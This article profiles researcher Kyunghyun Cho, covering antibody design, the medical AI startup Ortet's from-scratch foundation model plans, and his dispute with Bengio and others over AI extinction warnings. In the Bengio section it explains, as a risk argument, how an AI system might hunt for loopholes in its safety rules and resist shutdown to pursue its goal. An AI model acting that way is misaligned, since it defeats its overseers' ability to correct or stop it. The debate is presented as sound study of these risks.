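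Besides binding tightly to its target, an antibody drug must be stable, safe and possible to manufacture at scale, as *Guided Generation for Developable Antibodies* (2025) explains. Only trials in patients can show whether it treats a disease. Doctors already had approved antibody drugs against EGFR, HER2 and IL-6, so the experiments tested the design method more than they searched for a new treatment.

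Lab-in-the-loop also needed a starting antibody, which came from immunized animals. Newer systems can do without one. *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) describes a model that designs antibodies and other binding molecules from scratch. It succeeded for half of 18 targets, with only 4 to 24 designs tested for each pairing of molecule type and target. Some of its antibodies also provoked little immune response in panels of human donors, a property binding tests don't measure.

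### Ortet and Thoreau

Cho's company, Ortet, launched on September 29, 2026, with a $500 million commitment from Thoreau, which creates, buys and invests in health care businesses. Thoreau's other holdings include Ensemble, which manages more than $55 billion in patient revenue for health care providers, and Penelope Health, which tracks health policy.

Cho has four co-founders:

- Keunwoo Choi, the chief AI officer, built AI systems at Spotify, ByteDance and Genentech, among others.
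- Henri Dwyer, the chief technology officer, built Genentech's large cluster of graphics processors.
- Elman Mansimov, the chief science officer, did early work on generating images from text and later worked at Amazon Web Services.
- Jeff Hammerbacher, the chairman, founded the data company Cloudera and managed Facebook's data team.

Ortet plans to build a single foundation model, a large model that users can adapt to many tasks, that combines biological, clinical, operational and financial data on each patient. Most medical AI tools do one job with one kind of data. Ortet expects that what its model learns in one area will improve its work in the others. For example, whether a treatment helps someone depends on their biology and on whether they can get an appointment and pay for it.

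Ortet has secured its first cluster of graphics processors. As of October 19, 2026, its model was still in development, and the company had no demo and had not published a model or a test result, according to *一家连demo都没有的医疗大模型公司，凭什么拿到5亿美金？* (2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Yicai also reports that Thoreau is the only funder and will release the money as the work progresses. It inferred from Thoreau's holdings that Ortet can obtain all four kinds of data, but cited no agreement that gives Ortet access to patient records.

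### Specialized or general models

*Ortet Launches with $500M from Thoreau to Build Frontier AI Lab* (Pennic, 2026) and Yicai both reported that Ortet will train its models from scratch, though Ortet's launch announcement didn't mention this. Training from scratch means starting with random weights. Most medical AI companies instead adapt a general language model that can already process language and reason.

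The argument for training a medical model from scratch is that a general model applies patterns from ordinary text to medicine, and fine-tuning only partly corrects this. A patient's history also consists largely of dated events, measurements and bills, which are unlike an essay or a conversation. An investor who spoke to Yicai under the pseudonym Lu Wei said that Ortet's backers are betting that the foundation model is the real bottleneck in medical AI.

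Chen Gang, who founded a medical AI company, told Yicai that general models will improve quickly enough to absorb specialized abilities. He thought Ortet might end up borrowing from a general model anyway. Zhang Chao, the founder of another medical AI company, said that general models had already overtaken medical chatbots, but he saw an opportunity in records of how patients change, what doctors do and what results. He said training from scratch is worthwhile only if a company has plenty of good private data, a task clearly unlike ordinary language work, and gains large enough to cover the cost. He thought Ortet might meet two or even all three of these conditions.

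Yicai's main evidence against Ortet's approach was Delphi-2M, a disease-forecasting model that the article mistakenly described as a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, borrowed GPT-2's design but trained their own weights. Delphi-2M has 2.2 million parameters, while even the smallest GPT-2 has more than 100 million. It also replaces GPT-2's vocabulary of word pieces with about 1,270 codes, mostly for diseases. The team trained it for 200,000 steps on the records of 402,799 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Delphi-2M is therefore an example of Ortet's approach.

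Delphi-2M reads a person's diagnoses in order, with the age at each, and gives every disease i a rate λᵢ. The chance that disease j comes next is

λⱼ / Σᵢλᵢ

and the average wait until the next event is 1 / Σᵢλᵢ. If only two diseases were possible, with rates of 0.02 and 0.03 per year, the first would have a 40 percent chance of coming next, and the average wait would be 20 years.

Its average AUC was about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. It scored 0.67 on Danish records without retraining, compared with 0.69 in a similar British test. It roughly matched standard risk scores for heart disease and dementia, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test.

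So training from scratch can work, but Delphi-2M is tiny and learned almost entirely from diagnoses. Shmatko and colleagues found that about 2 million parameters was the best size for their data, so a much larger model would need much more data. Delphi-2M also learned quirks of record-keeping. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times higher in people who had other hospital records, partly because the study had no hospital records for some participants. Ortet could face the same problem when it combines bills, laboratory results and clinical notes from different sources.

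Models with specialized training have mostly outperformed general models in tests on hospital records. In tests by Lang1's developers, models without fine-tuning scored AUCs of only 36.6 to 71.7 percent on four of five tasks. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size. In *ReMedi* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked directly, predicted that nearly every patient would die, so it identified 99.6 percent of those who died but only 0.8 percent of those who survived. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 49 to 68 percent. In *GLoC-EHR* (2026), however, such reasoning made general models' predictions worse, and every trained model beat them by a wide margin.

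One exception is *MedJev* (2026), which presents a model that predicted readmission as well as models trained for that task, without such training itself. However, a simple word-count method beat it at predicting length of stay. Many of the general models in these tests were small or more than a year old, and far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. The results therefore don't rule out Chen's prediction.

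They also don't show that a company should start from scratch, because a general model can learn from health records too. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), a general model adapted to hospital records predicted deaths in intensive care with an AUC of 0.887. The AUC fell to 0.772 when the researchers replaced the written descriptions of medical events with bare codes, so the model's knowledge of language had helped even with structured records. Lang1 learned from 627 billion tokens, or word pieces, of internet text and only 80 billion of clinical text. On this evidence, adapting a general model is the safer choice for records that words can describe. Ortet's case is stronger for data such as raw biological measurements, if it can get enough of them.

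A team led by Faisal Mahmood at Harvard has built something close to the model that Ortet plans, although Yicai called Ortet's approach unprecedented. According to OncoDaily's *Jorge Reis-Filho*, the team's model, APOLLO, combines 28 types of data into one representation of each patient and was trained on 25 billion medical events from 7.2 million patients. Stanford HAI's *Why Zero Shot Clinical Predictions Are Risky* says models that generate patient histories are roughly where language models were between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and warns doctors against treating a simulated future as a reliable prediction. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that a general model could handle the conversation and call on a specialized one like Delphi-2M for the numbers.

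## His criticism of extinction warnings, and the replies

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which calls for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI and ranks that task with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of AI companies signed it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Hinton and Bengio, publicly disagreed with the statement, as Bengio acknowledged in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). Cho, Bengio's former postdoctoral fellow, does not sign such letters, and he explained his objections in a June 2023 interview with the technology news site VentureBeat.

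### The 2023 interview

Cho said he had read the whole transcript of a recent US Senate hearing on AI and "felt a bit sad." He accepted that nuclear weapons, climate change and a rogue AI could all be dangerous, but said talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room." He found no proposal in the hearing for dealing with the harm AI was already doing or for making use of its benefits. Senator Lindsey Graham had raised the military use of AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, could not suggest a way to regulate it. Nobody discussed how AI might make health care fairer.

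He thought it did so because it makes a great story, as people have always been fascinated by things that are unlike them but just as smart. He didn't mind the public's excitement, but he objected that scientists and policymakers, whose job is to be critical, were also swept up in it, whether hopeful or afraid. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task, had become "a magic wand" that kept people from thinking critically.

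When the interviewer brought up Hinton and Bengio, Cho said he had immense respect for both. He described their disagreement in terms of decision theory. To weigh an uncertain future, a person gives each possible outcome x a probability p(x) and a value u(x), and adds up the products:

Σₓ p(x)u(x)

In Cho's view, both choices are partly subjective, unlike results in the hard sciences, so scientists can reasonably differ about them.

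Cho objected to the special weight that the media gave to Hinton and Bengio. He called this the hero scientist narrative, and said it was the opposite of how machine learning had developed. Progress has come from thousands of people over decades, not from a scientist who spent 20 years in a laboratory and came out with AGI. Attention, which began with an intern's sketch, is one example. Cho had once thought hero stories were harmless fun, but he changed his mind when he saw letter after letter with Hinton's and Bengio's names at the top.

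He also disliked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money and effort into AI risk. He said the movement was "driving the whole thing" around AGI and extinction, and that too many people in Silicon Valley had a savior complex. He called them a loud fringe in both society and machine learning.

Cho did not want to write a letter of his own. He said it would be ridiculous to declare that a rogue AI could never turn everyone into paperclips, a standard example of a machine pursuing a trivial goal at humanity's expense. He preferred to keep showing students and the public small successes, which was why he was then spending half his time on drug design at Genentech. He also wanted schools to teach the basic ideas behind AI.

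Cho kept his own view of the risk to himself because he was only one person and his authority was "not well-calibrated." But he made a forecast when he said that both popular stories, that AI will kill everyone and that it will cure everything, were incorrect, and he gave no argument for it.

### Bengio's case for precaution

In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio replied to a dozen or so common objections. He starts from the steady growth of AI's abilities over decades and sees no scientific reason for it to stop at the human level. He argues that a system as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, which might improve AI much faster than people can.

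Nobody yet knows how to make such a system behave as its developers intend. Bengio explains the difficulty with a goal G and a set of safety rules S, written in ordinary language. If the system can't reach G while obeying every reasonable reading of S, it has an incentive to look for a reading that lets it reach G, as corporate lawyers look for loopholes in tax law. A more capable system will find more loopholes. Staying switched on also helps with almost any goal, so a system might resist shutdown even if nobody told it to protect itself.

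Laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Bengio therefore wants those who see nothing to worry about to provide very strong evidence before society takes the risk.

Bengio agrees with Cho that the probabilities are subjective, but concludes that people who disagree widely about them can still agree on precautions when the stakes are high enough. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs 100. If that chance is p, the measure saves 50p on average, so it is worth buying when p is above 2 percent. Someone who puts p at 5 percent should buy it and someone who puts p at 0.5 percent should not, which is Cho's point about subjectivity. But if the catastrophe costs 10,000, the threshold drops to 0.02 percent, and both people should buy it.

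The danger of this reasoning is that it can justify almost any precaution against a far-fetched threat if the potential loss is large enough. Critics compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Bengio replies that the chance isn't tiny, citing a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the probability of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. This is a stronger position than the one he held a year before this reply, when he called even "the tiniest probability" of a major catastrophe unacceptable, which does resemble Pascal's argument. Even so, his case for any given measure depends on how much it would reduce the risk and what would be lost by adopting it. He accepts that caution could delay a cure for cancer a bit, which is a serious drawback for Cho, who has moved his own work into medicine.

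Bengio had heard a similar complaint, that warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from other problems, from people who wanted him to stop giving them. He answered that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of child laborers. People worried about present harms and people worried about future ones both want governments to regulate AI, and recent bills tend to cover both. He thinks their quarrel mainly helps companies that want no regulation. This is a good reply to anyone who wants the warnings to stop, but Cho had not asked for that. He had complained that a hearing produced no proposals on other AI issues.

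### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Others shared Cho's complaint. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical response to the editorial, describes it as one of several attempts to set aside the question of extinction after it had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test so far. It reports three online experiments on 10,800 people in total, run in February, May and June 2024. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.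 Everyone then rated the different risks. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines.

| Rating | Scale | First measured | Repeated in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
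| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

Reading about extinction made people take extinction more seriously, but it did not consistently make them take present harms less seriously. The only result that suggests distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in June among a larger group. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

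These results are evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people worry less about other things. They can't settle Cho's complaint, which was about legislators. A person can take two dangers seriously at once, but a committee has limited time and can hear only so many witnesses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation.

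*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the distraction argument. It argues that critics have to show both that extinction talk causes the effects they blame on it and that those effects draw attention away from present harms. For example, ChatGPT may have caused the growth in AI hype and investment as well as the growth in extinction worries. The paper concedes that warnings can distract if they are abstract, deal only with systems that don't exist yet and play down current harms.

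By that standard, the Senate hearing is weak evidence for Cho's criticism. Graham did bring up a present use of AI, and the discussion stalled because Altman had no answer. Cho showed that the hearing included few proposals, but not that talk of extinction was the reason.

The distinction between present and hypothetical harm has also become less clear since 2023. Dawn Song, a computer scientist who studies AI security, wrote in July 2026 that her group's tests show AI agents finding and exploiting flaws in real software. Criminals could use that ability now, and a rogue AI would need it too, so work on defenses helps against both. In September, Connor Martin wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers had moved the risk of self-improving AI from an abstract idea to the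 center of public debate. These developments make it harder to dismiss the worry about extinction as a distraction from real problems, though they do not show that extinction is likely.

### How many researchers are worried

The 5 percent figure that Bengio cites comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It drew immediate criticism, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which reported that the survey may have leaned toward alarm. Katja Grace, who has led the survey series since 2016, defended it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings had led people to underrate its methods. Separately, skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society, and Cho said something similar about his own authority.

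Another large survey produced a result closer to Cho's view. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most about AI. The team answered the title question of RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not."

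The results of the two surveys may be compatible. Someone who puts extinction at 5 percent may still worry most about misinformation, which already exists. People asked an open question about their greatest worry name what is already on their minds, while a question about the probability of extinction makes them consider an outcome they might never have mentioned. Experts also disagree about what the danger is. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert said the biggest risk was that people dismiss catastrophe as impossible, and another considered "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" a more pressing risk.

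By late 2026 the mood had shifted. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In September, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, had said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

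Researchers can want a slowdown because of jobs, security or concentrated power, so majority support for one does not mean that most expect extinction. Cho also used "fringe" to mean a particular circle around effective altruism, which may still be small. But support for that circle's main practical demand, a slowdown, is no longer small, so "fringe" is an outdated description of the people who want to restrain AI.

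### Famous names and funding

The hero scientist argument is right that people in this debate cite scientists' prominence as a reason to trust their forecasts. Bengio, for example, wrote in a 2024 essay that "the three most cited experts in the field of AI are now worried." Citations measure influence on research and are weak evidence of skill at forecasting. Cho's complaint about the media also has support from researchers who are not known to share his views on effective altruism. Survey researchers quoted by Tech Brew (2025) said that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of opinion.

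But the argument only weakens appeals to authority. The reasoning about goals, rules and loopholes is just as good or bad whoever presents it. LeCun, who runs a laboratory with Cho, is as famous as Bengio, but his fame isn't evidence that AI is safe either.

The warnings have also become more collective. When he wrote the essay, Bengio was chairing an international report on AI safety with more than 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, many of whom know the technology at first hand, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary. The web page still lists well-known signatories first, a custom Cho had noticed three years earlier. They include John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines,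 and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI.

Cho himself has praised great individuals. On the Super Data Science Podcast in March 2026, he called Bengio, LeCun, Hinton and Jürgen Schmidhuber "visionaries" who had seen today's AI coming 30 or 40 years ago. His position is consistent if he means that foresight about research doesn't extend to predicting catastrophe. But he still has to explain why their views on what AI might do next deserve no extra weight, given that they were right so early about what it would be able to do.

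His point about money has a factual basis. In an editor's note to the interview, VentureBeat pointed out that the Center for AI Safety says it gets over 90 percent of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, prominent donors in effective altruism. Such funding can determine which arguments get staff, publicity and meetings with legislators, so it is relevant to Cho's complaint about crowded rooms, but not to whether the arguments are sound. Bengio makes a similar charge against the other side, that opponents of regulation often stand to profit from faster development, but this doesn't show whether their arguments are sound either. Effective altruists helped to build the campaign, but donations can't explain all of its support, since the company employees who signed in 2026 had strong financial reasons not to.

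### Remarks in 2026

When the podcast host asked Cho how different the world would be in some years or decades, he said he had "no clue." Unlike many of his colleagues, he said, he did not grow up on science fiction and still rarely reads it, so his imagination is "slightly down to earth." He said changes look dramatic in advance but much less so in hindsight. He expects people ten years from now to agree that AI has changed things, but not to feel that they live in a completely new world.

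Cho's view is about how change feels, and people get used to very large changes. It doesn't answer Bengio, since anyone looking back in ten years will have survived, but it explains why Cho finds extinction stories unpersuasive. It also fits the book he recommended on the show, Neil Lawrence's *The Atomic Human*. He praised it for explaining what to worry about without the trappings of science fiction.

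By then he was also putting his call for education into practice. In the spring of 2026 he taught machine learning to about 200 NYU undergraduates in a course built around coding agents, programs that write software on request. He had assumed that computer science students used them daily, but about 80 percent had never installed one. Each Monday he taught an algorithm, then went to his office and used an agent to build a web application with that algorithm. On Wednesday he took the class through the full record of his exchanges with the agent, and the students built their own versions. He wanted them to make their mistakes at school rather than at work. He also wanted such tools to benefit the other 99 percent of people, not only a few star engineers.

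Cho's belief in collective science also shapes his views on research culture. He recalled that researchers in Korea "grind a lot," but often alone. In Finland he worked regular hours, also rather alone. In North America he found research "extremely collective." He attributed this to people arriving from everywhere and having to work together. He wants the Global AI Frontier Lab to pass on this collective way of working, so its Korean visitors, who come from seven institutions, stay for three months to a year.

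He was blunter in Seoul on July 3, 2026, at a symposium held by South Korea's science ministry. According to the ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026), in *조경현 뉴욕대 "韓 AI, 추격보다 큰 문제 도전할 용기부터"*, Cho said that defeatism had spread through Korean AI research, and that whenever OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sets a new direction, Koreans first look for reasons not to compete. He granted that the country has limited resources and must choose its priorities, but said the greater problem was fear of never reaching the frontier, which narrows what researchers try and drives ambitious students to Silicon Valley or New York. He also said governments and companies were wrong to assign specific technical tasks. He argued that researchers understand the problems best, so they should set their own direction and have years to work on questions they may well fail to answer.

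That same month, *Pacing the Frontier* called for the means to slow frontier AI development, while Cho was urging his fellow Koreans to reach the frontier.
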